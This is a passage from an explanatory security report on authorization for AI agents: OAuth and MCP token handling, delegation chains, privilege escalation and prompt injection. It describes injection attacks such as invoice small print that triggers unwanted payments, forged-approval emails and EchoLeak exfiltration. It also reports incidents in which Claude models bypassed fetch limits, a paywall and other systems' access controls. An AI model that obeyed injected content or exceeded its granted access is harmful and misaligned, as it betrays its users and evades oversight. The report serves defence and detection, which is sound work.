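The user connects a genuine agent through the proxy and approves access. Later, an attacker registers a client with the same proxy and sends the user a link. When she opens it, the storage service recognises the cookie from her earlier approval and the proxy's identifier, and skips the consent page. The proxy then sends an authorization code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges it for a token that gives access to her files through the proxy.

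This is close to what happened at Tymshare. The storage service correctly identifies the proxy, but the proxy is now working for someone the user never approved. To prevent the attack, the proxy must record which clients each user has approved and ask her about any new one before contacting the storage service. Its consent page must name the client, the permissions and the address that will receive the tokens. The proxy must also check that this address exactly matches the registered one. MCP deprecated dynamic registration in July 2026, but proxies that still support it remain exposed.

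### Tokens in the wrong place

In token passthrough, an MCP server forwards the token it received instead of exchanging it. If the finance department's server did this, the ledger would have to accept a token issued for a different service. That would break the audience check that keeps one compromised service from using its callers' tokens elsewhere. It would also let a client go straight to the ledger and avoid any limits the MCP server applies, such as a maximum number of entries per hour. The Model Context Protocol guidance adds that the ledger's log may show a different source from the server that sent the request.

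As a test, the analyst sends the MCP server a valid token issued for some other service, then sends the ledger a valid token issued for the MCP server. Both must refuse the tokens.

A token can also reach the right service from the wrong agent or for the wrong task. *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026) calls this instance spoofing and proposes tying each delegation to the user's face. When the user approves a task, the system combines the agent's identifier and the permitted scope with measurements from a fresh image of their face. The identity provider can recover the identifier and scope only with the user's stored face data, so nobody can attach the approval to a different agent. In a test on a standard set of face images, the system recognised 96% of genuine matches and accepted no false ones.

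The method gives good evidence that a particular person approved a particular agent. But a 4% failure rate would irritate anyone who approves tasks all day, and a sub-agent created partway through a task has to go back to the user for approval. Benjamin and colleagues suggest reserving the method for critical tasks. For ordinary tasks, a sender-constrained token prevents other agents from using it, but the same agent could still use it for a different task. To prevent that, the token must describe the task, such as a payment to one supplier up to a stated amount, and the service must check the description. Surapani and colleagues note that an OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can carry such details, but that ordinary scopes leave out the purpose, the permitted recipients and the number of uses.

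MCP's July revision introduced a related risk. The protocol no longer keeps sessions, so a server that needs to keep data between calls, such as a half-finished payment batch, gives the model an identifier to send back with later calls. Anyone who obtains or guesses the identifier could try to continue the batch. The server should therefore accept the identifier only from the user for whom it created the batch, and must not treat it as proof of identity.

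### Authority that outlives its task

The invoice assistant's refresh tokens keep working after the employee moves to another department, unless someone revokes the grant. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that companies have long run background jobs with standing access, but expects agents to make the practice more common.

Surapani and colleagues call the gradual loss of justification "authorization decay". A token may remain valid after the task is complete or the user has changed her instructions. A call that was justified at the first step may no longer be justified by the fiftieth. Expiry times help only a little, because a task can finish at any moment before the token expires.

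Token exchange can make this worse. In the standard's delegation example, the subject token has 50 seconds left at the time of the exchange, and the new token lasts an hour. The standard doesn't forbid this. An authorization server can prevent it by never issuing a token that outlasts the one it received. An analyst can check whether the server follows this rule by comparing the two expiry times.

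South also suggests limiting a credential to a fixed number of uses. This suits an agent that can make hundreds of calls before a five-minute token expires. If the assistant received 40 invoices this morning, its token could allow 40 ledger entries. The limit should leave room for retries, since repeated approval requests encourage users to grant broad, permanent permission.

### A grant passed through two sub-agents

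Suppose the invoice assistant hands the job of finding invoices to a reading agent, which hands each attachment to a scanning agent. Each handover is a new grant of authority. Attenuation requires each grant to be no wider than the one before, and the scanning agent needs very little authority.

| Stage | Without attenuation | With attenuation |
|---|---|---|
| The employee authorises the assistant | Read mail, create ledger entries, prepare payments | The same |
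| The assistant calls the reading agent | The same | Read the invoice folder for ten minutes |
| The reading agent calls the scanning agent | The same | Read one attachment, once |
| Someone misleads the scanning agent | It can read all her mail and prepare a payment | It can return false figures |

The last row also shows the limits of attenuation. The scanning agent can no longer prepare a payment, but the assistant can, and it relies on the figures returned up the delegation chain.

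Token exchange is one of two ways the company can narrow the grants. Each agent requests a narrower token from the authorization server before it calls the next agent. Every handover goes through the server, which can refuse it, but each exchange takes time. The standard doesn't require the new scope to be narrower, so the company has to set that rule itself.

Alternatively, an agent can narrow a token without contacting the issuer. Macaroons and Biscuits are token formats that let the holder add restrictions, such as a time limit or a single permitted file. The next agent can add more restrictions but can't remove any. These formats derive from Hardy's capabilities, and they suit agents that create many short-lived helpers. However, the issuer may not know which tokens exist, which makes them hard to cancel. Within one company, token exchange is usually the better choice for anything that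 can move money.

Both methods depend on somebody describing the subtask precisely, which is harder for "sort out the disputed invoices" than for "read one attachment". A company that can't say in advance what a subtask involves will tend to grant too much authority.

### What the July 2026 MCP rules fix and leave open

MCP's latest revision became final on July 28. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that developers were by then downloading MCP's software development kits more than 400 million times a month, so even small changes to the authorization rules affect many agents. Model Context Protocol's post on the release candidate (2026) lists six changes to these rules.

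The most important change for security addresses mix-up attacks. An agent that uses many MCP servers also deals with many authorization servers, and a malicious one may trick it into handing over an authorization code that an honest one issued. Before sending the user to sign in, the client must now record which authorization server it chose. When the code arrives, the client compares the issuer named in the response with its record and stops if they differ. The client may still proceed if the response names no issuer and the authorization server never advertised that it would include one. The maintainers expect a later version to close this gap.

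A second change ties a client's registration to the authorization server that issued it, so the client has to register again if an MCP server moves to a different authorization server. The other four changes clarify how clients state what kind of application they are, request refresh tokens, add scopes and find an authorization server's details. The audience rules are older, since Model Context Protocol (2025) already required clients to name the intended server in every token request.

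The rule on adding scopes works against attenuation. If the assistant lacks permission for a call, the MCP server replies with the scopes the call needs. The client should then request those scopes together with all the ones it requested before, so that it doesn't lose access partway through a task. A long task can therefore end with a much broader token than it began with. To avoid this, an operator can have the client obtain a separate token for the call that needs extra scopes and discard it afterwards.

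Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* argues that the changes improve how a client authenticates to a server but don't address the agent's identity, the authorization of individual requests, delegation or audit. Tigera sells security software, so it has an interest in pointing out gaps, but the rules largely support its view. They cover the path from the client to the MCP server and leave the operator to decide how that server authenticates to the systems behind it, so a company could comply fully and still have the salary problem.

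### Draft standards for chains

Token exchange can record a chain of actors, but different kinds of token express it differently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes one consistent format and a way to state what type of party each actor is. A service could then tell whether the current actor was a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent. This is one person's proposal to the IETF, and the April version was set to expire on November 1, 2026, so it is too early for companies to build on its details.

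Other drafts address related parts of the problem. *OAuth for AI Agents on Behalf of Users*, which South discusses, covers the first step, in which a user delegates to a named agent. OAuth Identity Chaining, which Benjamin and colleagues cite, is meant to carry a user's identity and authority from one organisation's authorization server to another's. Surapani and colleagues describe the Agent Identity Protocol, in which each handover adds a narrower permission and evidence of where it came from. They regard the agreement among such proposals as an intuition shared by a few early sources. There is no settled way to describe a task so that a machine can interpret the limits and its user can understand them.

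In the meantime, a company can use token exchange inside its own boundary, where one authorization server can enforce the rules. Between companies, it is safer to limit delegation chains to a single handover, with a separate grant for each outside agent.

### How abuse appears in logs

An analyst can rarely detect this kind of abuse from the logs of a single service, because the token is valid and the caller is expected. The analyst has to compare each call with other information, such as the user's own permissions or the record of the task.

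| Abuse | What to look for |
|---|---|
| A confused deputy | A successful call to a target that the user has no permission to access |
| Deceptive consent | A new grant to an application that few colleagues use, followed by heavy reading |
| Reused consent | A newly registered client that receives a code with no record of a consent page |
| Token passthrough | A service that accepted a token with a different audience |
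| A token moved to another agent or task | The same token with two agents or two task identifiers |
| Authority that outlives its task | Calls after the recorded end of the task |

The first comparison turns the formal condition into a search a company can run every night. The search will flag some legitimate cases, such as the average salary, which the analyst can record as exceptions.

MCP's July revision makes it easier to link the logs of different systems by standardizing the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier. An analyst can then follow one tool call from the assistant through the MCP server to the ledger. These identifiers help reconstruct events but are not proof, because a compromised service could change them. The authorization server's own record of token exchanges is better evidence because it shows who requested each token, for whom and for which service.

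### Revoking a chain

When the employee withdraws her grant, the agents further down the chain may keep acting on it. Jones and colleagues explain that a token exchange is a one-time event that creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. Cancelling the old token doesn't cancel the new one unless the company has arranged for it.

The delay can be longer than any one token's lifetime. Suppose every token lasts an hour and the authorization server checks only that an incoming token hasn't expired. The employee withdraws her grant just after the assistant receives a token. The assistant exchanges it 59 minutes later, and the reading agent does the same shortly before its own token expires. The scanning agent could still be working almost three hours after the withdrawal. If no token could outlast the one exchanged for it, all three agents would stop within an hour of the withdrawal.

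A quicker withdrawal should travel in this order:

1. The authorization server cancels the grant and its refresh tokens, and refuses to exchange any token that came from them.
2. It notifies the services that accept those tokens. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines messages for this purpose.
3. Each service blocks the affected tokens, including those that name a sub-agent as the current actor. To find them, it needs an identifier for the original grant in every token.
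4. The program that runs the agents stops any sub-agents still at work, since they may hold data they have already read.

Tokens that agents narrowed on their own are the hardest to cancel, because the authorization server may have no list of them. Short lifetimes and limits on the number of uses matter most for these tokens. South also distinguishes revoking an agent's access from removing the agent. An agent whose tokens have been revoked may still be registered with several services and able to request new tokens, so a company that suspects the agent itself has to delete its identity everywhere.

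For abuse of delegated authority, the three questions have less reassuring answers than for credential theft:

- **Is the target the same?** Yes. The attacker wants the use of someone else's permissions, as the user at Tymshare did.
- **Is the way in the same?** Partly. Deceptive consent, misdirected tokens and forgotten grants are all old. But a request in ordinary language can now lead a program to use any permission it holds, and an agent can create new links in the chain while it works.
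- **Does the old control still work?** Yes, where the abuse breaks a rule that a service can check, such as the audience of a token, the client that the user approved or the user's own permissions. If the user has the permission and the agent uses it for something she never wanted, every one of those checks succeeds.

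## Checking for privilege escalation

Privilege escalation, unlike abuse of delegated authority, involves a permission that nobody granted. Vertical escalation means gaining a higher role, such as administrator. Horizontal escalation means reaching the resources of another user with the same role.

An online bank could suffer both horizontal and vertical escalation. If a customer changes the account number in a web address and sees a stranger's statement, she has escalated horizontally. If she finds a staff page for raising transfer limits and can use it, she has escalated vertically. In both cases the bank knows who she is but doesn't check whether she is allowed to do what she asked. Horizontal escalation often exposes one account at a time, while a higher role may expose all of them at once.

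The invoice assistant would escalate horizontally if it read a colleague's mailbox, and vertically if it gained the right to release payments. An agent can also gain permissions without bypassing any check, because its access comes from several systems and sometimes depends on settings it can edit.

### The role that manages agent identities

A company that gives each agent its own identity needs someone to administer those identities, and the administrator's role can itself have flaws. Microsoft offers agent identities, as a preview, in Entra ID, its directory of an organisation's accounts, and created an Agent ID Administrator role to manage them. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* describes how the role's permissions extended much further than Microsoft had documented.

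Applications sign in to Entra as service principals, which are identities with their own roles and permissions. The new role should have covered only identities for agents, but Silverfort, an identity security company, found that someone with this role alone could become the owner of service principals unrelated to agents. An owner can add a new credential and sign in as the application. This is horizontal escalation if the application has ordinary permissions and vertical escalation if it is an administrator. In Silverfort's demonstration, a test user took over an application that had the Global Administrator role.

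Silverfort thinks the flaw came from how Microsoft built agent identities. They are a special type of service principal, so permission to change their owners seems to have carried over to other service principals. The role was also easy to assign carelessly, because Microsoft labeled it as privileged in the documentation but not in the administration screens.

Silverfort reported the flaw on March 1, 2026, and Microsoft finished rolling out a fix on April 9. ThaiCERT's *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation* (2026) warns that an attacker who took over a powerful identity might have gained control of an organisation's whole directory. About 99% of the customer environments that Silverfort examined had at least one privileged service principal. But few companies were using the new role yet, so the number at immediate risk was probably small.

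This escalation involved no AI model and came from an old kind of fault, a role with too broad a scope. Agents are relevant because vendors add new types of identity for them, and new roles to manage those identities, on top of existing ones. An analyst can check such a role by assigning it to a test account and trying to change an identity that the role should not control. The check is worth repeating after each update while the product is in preview.

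### Settings that an agent can edit

An agent's settings determine which tools it can call, which credentials its program attaches and which actions need a person's approval. If the agent can write to the file or table that holds these settings, it can grant itself anything they control.

In the ServiceNow case, the example agent had permission to create records in any table, which effectively let it assign roles. Fixing the sign-in would not have removed an administrator account that an attacker had already created. Ash, the OpenClaw agent, had similar power over its own tool settings and administrative access.

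Each agent's settings need protection from other agents as well as from the agent itself. Suppose the invoice assistant can't edit its own settings, but a coding agent can write to the folder that contains them. Anyone who can influence the coding agent can then add a tool to the assistant. The delegation graph therefore needs an arrow from the coding agent to the assistant, even though people wouldn't usually think of this access as delegation. The simplest fix is to keep settings where no agent can write and to require a person's own sign-in for any change.

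### Harmless permissions that combine

Some privilege escalation requires neither a flaw nor a changed setting. Suppose the company extends the invoice assistant to answer suppliers' questions about late payments. The assistant then needs two new permissions, each with a sensible purpose.

| Permission | Who approved it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Read the ledger | The finance department | To find out whether the company has paid an invoice |
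| Send email to suppliers | The mail administrator | To tell the supplier the answer |
| Send one supplier another supplier's prices | Nobody | None |

If the company has 400 suppliers, the assistant can read 400 records and write to 400 recipients, so there are 160,000 ways to pair a record with a recipient. In 400 of these pairings, a supplier receives its own record. Each of the other 159,600 would disclose one supplier's prices to another. The two approvals together made all these pairings possible, but neither approver considered them.

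Confusing two similar company names would be enough to cause such a disclosure. The ledger would log a permitted read, and the mail service would log a permitted message. An analyst who looked at one call at a time would find no escalation, since the assistant holds the permission for each. The analyst has to treat the combination as a separate permission and ask who granted it.

The accounts employee can also read the ledger and send email. The company accepts that because she knows prices are confidential and would have to answer for disclosing them. When the company gives an agent the same two permissions, it loses both safeguards and does not replace them.

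Identity management partly addresses this with separation of duties, which prevents one person from both adding a supplier and paying it, for example. Auditors keep a list of role combinations that no one may hold. This works well for a few stable roles in one system, but an agent's tools may belong to several departments, and a developer can add new tools at any time.

### Why authorization misses combinations

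Surapani and colleagues call limits on combined access "aggregation bounds" and include them among seven requirements for authorizing agents. They identify these limits and enforcement while the agent is running as the main unresolved gaps. Their judgement is based on published designs, not product tests, but the example of the suppliers' prices supports it.

Access control normally evaluates one operation at a time. Even if every call were checked outside the model, checking each one alone would miss the disclosure. Surapani and colleagues describe a call by its chain of principals, operation, target, arguments, scope, session context and evidence of where the content came from. The mail service can check the recipient and the scope, but it seldom has the evidence of origin it would also need to recognise another supplier's prices in the message.

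That evidence is hard to keep because a language model rewrites what it reads. If the assistant reads ten suppliers' records and then writes one sentence, nobody can say for certain which records the sentence draws on. A cautious program would treat the sentence as containing all ten and block an honest reply, while a lenient one would let a paraphrased price through.

Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that an agent that remembers earlier sessions can accumulate access across them without fixed access rules detecting it. For example, a limit that reset after each task would miss a price that the assistant saved in March and mentioned in June. They also argue that existing identity systems were not designed to judge whether a combination of tools and data still fits the task that justified it. That judgement is especially hard when the task is described only in a sentence someone typed.

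In the meantime, a company can rule out dangerous combinations by hand. The assistant's program could fetch only the records of the supplier it is answering, send the reply only to that supplier and start each reply with an empty context. That would remove all 159,600 unwanted pairings, provided the program reliably identified the supplier. But somebody has to notice each dangerous combination first. An agent with 30 tools has 435 pairs to consider, and some disclosures require three tools.

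### Access that only grows

An employee who moves from purchasing to accounts often gets new permissions and keeps the old ones. Security teams call this access creep. It can happen faster with an agent, because a failed call is an obvious reason to add a permission, and under the MCP rules a client that needs a new scope also requests its earlier ones again. Developers have little reason to remove a permission, since removing it might break the agent and leaving it causes no visible trouble.

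Privilege creep is unlikely to appear in a vulnerability database, because no product is at fault. It increases the damage from other attacks. Someone who steals the agent's token gets all the permissions the agent has accumulated, and each extra permission adds to the combinations an attacker could use.

Kurtz and Krawiecka recommend just-in-time provisioning, in which the company grants access when a task needs it and withdraws it when the task is complete. Their goal is for an agent to have no standing access. The invoice assistant needs standing access to the mailbox to watch for new invoices, but the company could wait until an invoice arrives before giving it permission to prepare a payment.

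An analyst can measure privilege creep by comparing the permissions an agent holds with those it has used in the past three months. Unused permissions are candidates for removal, although the agent may need a few of them only at the end of the financial year. Large companies will have to automate the comparison. Almost half of Silverfort's customers with agent identities had more than 100 such identities.

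### Escalation without an attacker

An agent can escalate its privileges without outside prompting when it meets a restriction during its task and looks for another way to finish. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models. Under the test for borderline cases, these fall into more than one class.

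| What Claude did | Whose limit it exceeded | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | The server's owner | Privilege escalation |
| Worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee | The data's owner | Privilege escalation, if the owner really meant to restrict the data |
| Used URL shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool | Anthropic | Privilege escalation |
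| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | Anthropic | Abuse of delegated authority, because it used its ordinary web access for something nobody wanted |

Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that most of the cases emerged from a transcript review that began in July, and that Anthropic did not give the number of incidents or the share of runs that contained them. The report is therefore good evidence that agents do these things, but it cannot be used to estimate how often. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

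It can be hard to tell whether an agent escalated its privileges at all. Reuters' *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude bypassed a paywall without human authorization to obtain aggregate voter counts from the US state of Georgia. Claude did not enter the voter registration system or change any records. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* reports that Claude had requested a token for a dashboard whose data is normally sold. But Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026) reports that Georgia's secretary of state's office replied that the information was free on its public Data Hub.

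If the office is right, Claude obtained nothing that the state was keeping from the public, but it may still have used a route that the state meant to close. Whether or not the office is right, Anthropic had not authorised the action. The analyst has to check both the permissions granted by the system's owner and those granted by the agent's principal, because an agent can stay within either set while exceeding the other.

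Agents also pick up credentials. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic's findings on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which included "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens in internal pilot usage", a setting closer to an ordinary office than a hacking test is. If an agent takes a key from a file and signs in with it, the analyst should record credential theft and impersonation, as for a human thief, because someone has to replace the key. The agent has also escalated its privileges if the key allows more than its principal did, since permission to read a file doesn't include permission to use a key inside it. Replacing the key doesn't address the escalation, because the agent may use the next key it finds.

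The most serious cases came from tests of hacking ability. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 used another system's leaked credentials to enter a security company's database. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) connects Anthropic's first disclosure of these incidents, in July, with OpenAI's disclosure the same month of the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

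Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope, with effects on real people and organisations, in 9 of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with the internet deliberately connected and the usual cyber safeguards off. An assistant that processes invoices works under very different conditions, so the figure is weak evidence of how often it would escalate its privileges.

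### The agent as an insider

Identity security classes harm that begins with legitimate access as an insider threat. This category covers employees who steal, employees who are careless, and employees whose accounts or actions an outsider controls. The incidents that Anthropic assessed in September most resemble carelessness. Anthropic found that the models were reckless, because they kept trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. It also found that their reasoning was biased, because they explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence.

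A closer counterpart to the malicious insider is what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, in which a model acts on its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model.

The comparison with employees has limits. A company restrains its staff partly through contracts and the threat of dismissal, which do not restrain an agent. Copies of an agent may also fail together, whereas a careless employee usually acts alone. In one of the September incidents, four separate runs with Claude Opus 4.7 all attacked the same target.

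An agent has escalated its privileges if it acquires a permission that no grantor meant it to have. If an agent acquires an administrator's role this way, it has escalated whether it misunderstood its task, ignored a limit or obeyed a malicious email, and the company must withdraw the role in every case.

The agent's reasons matter more for choosing a fix. Anthropic reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when it had clues that nobody had authorised it, so a clear statement of scope would probably help with that model. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous, so it also needs a technical barrier. If an agent had tried to conceal what it did, the company would also have to search more widely and distrust any log the agent could edit.

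An agent's written reasoning is weak evidence of its motives. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. By September, it had changed its view and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

### What the logs show

Escalation often leaves a record of a change, so it is easier to find than abuse of a permission the agent already had. But many such changes are routine, which makes escalation harder to spot.

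| Escalation | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Through an administrator's role | A new owner for a service identity, then a new credential, then a sign-in |
| Through settings | A change to an agent's tools or approvals that an agent made, followed by a call that would previously have failed |
| Through a combination | A read in one system and a message from another in the same task, to someone who may not see what the agent read |
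| Through access creep | Permissions that the agent has not used for months |
| On the agent's own initiative | A refused call, then success by another route or with a credential that nobody issued to the agent |

According to Silverfort, the Entra flaw was easy to miss because a change of owner looks like normal administration unless the analyst compares the role of the person who made it with the type of identity affected. New credentials on powerful service identities should be rare enough for someone to review each one.

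To detect an agent escalating its privileges on its own initiative, the company has to keep records of refused calls, which some systems discard. A refusal alone is weak evidence, since agents make mistakes, but it is worth investigating if the agent gets the same data from a different address minutes later.

The analyst should judge the agent's actions before reading its explanation of them. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, but these missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such classifier, which stops an attempt to escape a test environment before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

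The answers to the three questions are mixed:

- **Is the target the same?** Usually. Attackers want a higher role or another user's data, as before. When an agent escalates on its own, nobody has chosen a target, and it may be any system that stands between the agent and a finished task.
- **Is the way in the same?** Partly. Badly limited roles and forgotten permissions are old. It is new for a program to look for a way around a refusal when nobody has told it to, or to combine tools in an order that no developer planned.
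- **Does the old control still work?** Yes, for a single role or permission. Narrow roles, regular reviews and protected settings all apply to agents. They don't cover combinations across systems, because no single service has enough information to refuse them. Restrictions that people respect without enforcement, such as an unguarded key in a shared folder, offer little protection against an agent that tries every route it can find.

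## Testing what happens when content changes the agent's instructions

A dishonest supplier emails the accounts employee an invoice with small print below the usual figures. The small print instructs any software that reads the document to also prepare payment for the supplier's earlier invoices, which the company has put on hold because the goods never arrived. The employee has asked her assistant to process only new invoices, but it prepares a payment that includes the held ones.

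Every identity check along the way succeeds:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| The employee's sign-in | Genuine. She used her passkey that morning |
| The assistant's workload certificate | Genuine. The right program is running on the right machine |
| The access token | Valid for the payment system, and the assistant holds the matching key |
| The scope | Creating draft payments, which is what the assistant is doing |
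| The employee's own permissions | She may create draft payments too |
| The log entry | Accurate. It names both the employee and the assistant |

The supplier didn't steal a credential or impersonate anyone. Even a list of verified bank accounts wouldn't stop the payment, because the money would go to the supplier's usual account. Only the reason for the payment is wrong, and none of these checks examines it. An approver still has to release the payment, but she sees only a draft payment to a familiar supplier, prepared by the usual assistant.

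### Why authentication cannot reveal the cause

The company could also authenticate the email, but that would only confirm that the supplier sent it. The supplier is entitled to send invoices and the assistant to read them, but nobody gave the supplier the right to instruct the assistant.

The model can easily lose that distinction because the invoice arrives in the same stream of text as the employee's request. Surapani and colleagues describe the model as treating all the text as equally authoritative. This is a little too strong for current models, because developers train them to rank instructions by source. But the ranking is only a learned tendency, and a persuasive passage can override it. Labelling the invoice as untrusted may help, but the model receives the label as more text.

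The model then returns a tool call containing a tool's name and arguments. The call doesn't identify the passage that prompted it, so the payment system couldn't check the cause even if someone wrote a rule requiring it to.

Content stored in an agent's memory can also cause a call much later. Surapani and colleagues cite Patlan and others, who showed that agents can be more vulnerable to instructions in memory than to direct ones, because the model treats a stored entry as established context.

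After an incident, an analyst can test the cause by rerunning the assistant on the same context without the small print. If the extra payment disappears, the small print probably caused it. The analyst should run the assistant several times with the small print and several times without it, since a model's output varies. The test is possible only if the program saved the whole context as well as the tool calls.

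### Four properties of a secure action

Siu and colleagues argue that no action is secure or insecure in itself. It depends on the context, which includes the user's request, the steps so far, the agent's memory and the permissions of everyone involved. In their framework, a secure action has four properties:

| Property | What it requires | Does the payment have it? | What a checker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
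| Task alignment | The agent may accept the user's request, and its steps so far serve that request | Yes, until this call. The assistant was processing new invoices | The purpose of the task |
| Action alignment | This particular action serves the task | No. Nobody asked for the old invoices | The purpose of the task, and whether this action serves it |
| Source authorization | The instructions behind the action came from an authenticated source | No. They came from a supplier's document | Which passage caused the action, and where it came from |
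| Data isolation | Information reaches only recipients who may have it | Yes. The payment system may receive these details | Where the information came from, and who may receive it |

An authenticated source here means a signed-in user or a system process. A supplier's email therefore doesn't count, even if the mail server has verified the sender.

An identity system can help enforce source authorization and data isolation, because it records who has signed in and who may access what. But it can't determine which passage caused an action, or where a piece of information came from once the model has rewritten it. It barely helps with the two alignment properties, which require a judgement about purpose.

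One alignment property concerns the agent's whole task and the other concerns individual actions, and an agent can violate either without an attacker. One of Siu and colleagues' examples is a cooking assistant that a user has asked to order ingredients. If it starts shopping for a frying pan because the recipe recommends one, it has drifted from its task. If a user asks it for recipes and it switches on the microphone to listen for ideas, it is still doing the same task, but that action doesn't belong to the task.

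Siu and colleagues represent the missing knowledge as "oracle functions", ideal sources of information that real systems can only approximate. One of these functions identifies which inputs acted as instructions for an action. They consider building it an open problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

Their combined definition has a flaw in how it treats sources. In another example, a recipe website contains text that leads the cooking assistant to pay with a particular card. They count this as a violation even though the payment serves the task, because only the user should choose the card. But their formula accepts instructions from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task:

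*secure = task alignment AND action alignment AND (authenticated source OR action alignment) AND data isolation*

Any action that meets the second condition also meets the third, so the condition on sources has no effect. Under this formula, the card payment counts as secure.

The same gap would matter for invoices. If a fraudster replaces the supplier's account number with his own, an agent that enters it is doing exactly what the employee asked. For a few arguments, such as a bank account, the company should require an authorised source even when the action fits the task.

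Siu and colleagues matched the attacks in 87 papers to the four properties, but they don't claim the list is complete. Their framework is also limited to one agent working for one user, so it doesn't specify which checks apply when the assistant hands an invoice to a scanning agent.

### Phishing, forged requests and SQL injection

People often compare prompt injection to phishing an employee. *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) reports that OpenAI treats prompt injection as a kind of social engineering, and that attacks succeeded half the time before OpenAI's fixes. Prompt injection is more like invoice fraud, in which a criminal persuades an employee to make a payment, than ordinary phishing, which aims to steal a password.

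In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) had an AI attacker write business emails to an email assistant, trying to make it send a reply that its user had not authorised. The attacker revised the email after each failure. With three series of up to 15 attempts per scenario, it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The original emails had worked in 0.67%. The most common trick, a familiar one in fraud, was to quote a forged earlier message in which the user appeared to give permission. Emails that were supposed to rely on argument alone rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded in 79% of cases against GPT-5.2, although some of them also included a false claim of approval.

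The comparison with employees is weaker on scale, because one successful email could mislead assistants at many companies. The best emails written against Claude Sonnet 4.6, sent unchanged to other models, worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases, on GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. A suspicious employee can also warn her colleagues or phone the supplier, but an assistant can do so only if someone has given it the means.

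Cross-site request forgery is a closer match for what happens to the credentials. In this attack, a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to her bank, where she is still signed in. The browser attaches her session cookie, so the bank receives an authenticated request that she never meant to make. The assistant's program attaches a valid token to a harmful call in much the same way. A common defense against request forgery is to put an unpredictable value, which the malicious page can't read, in the website's own forms and reject requests without it. A similar check wouldn't stop the assistant's harmful call, because the call comes from the right program by the usual route rather than from an outside page.

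SQL injection, like prompt injection, mixes instructions with data. A careless website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so the visitor can type text that the database runs as part of the command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never interprets the text as a command. Language models have no equally strict separation, and an assistant has to interpret content such as an invoice to do its job.

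Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that complete separation would be a poor goal anyway. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. If the approval is real, it should affect what the assistant does. A system that kept all outside text from influencing its actions would also ignore genuine approvals.

One test of two defences based on separation used 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which either falsely claimed that someone had already authorised the assistant to act or said only that an automatic reply would be fine. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's filter for injected instructions, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was a hard test, because a claim of approval isn't a command and the filters had no information about what the user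 had really authorised, but a fraudster can make the same kind of claim.

The second defence was SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model trained to resist injection. When the user had asked only for something like a summary, SecAlign still replied to 88.2% of the emails that contained a false claim and 85.1% of those that didn't, compared with 54.0% and 49.8% for ordinary Llama. The false claim made little difference to either model, so most of these errors came from doing more than the user asked rather than from the claim itself. On 4,300 injections written by people for a public contest, neither model sent anything, but SecAlign reported only 54.6% as suspicious, compared with 89.8% for Llama.

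### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the security research team Aim Labs reported a flaw it named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a company's emails and documents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished its patch in May, and the researchers published their findings on June 11. Aim Labs described EchoLeak as the first zero-click vulnerability found in an AI system, meaning the victim didn't have to open or click on anything.

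The attack worked in outline as follows:

1. An outsider with no account at the company sent an employee one email containing instructions for Copilot.
2. Copilot answers questions by first searching for relevant material and adding it to the model's context. This brought the outsider's email into the same context as private company data.
3. The model followed the email's instructions and picked out some of the private data.
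4. The data then left the company inside a web address that led to the attacker's server.

Willison (2025) calls this an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, in which the assistant hides private data in a link's address and the user's click delivers it. A click isn't always necessary, because a browser that loads an image automatically also sends the image's address to a server. Microsoft had defences against such attacks, but Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that this one evaded its injection filter and got around its removal of links, among other protections.

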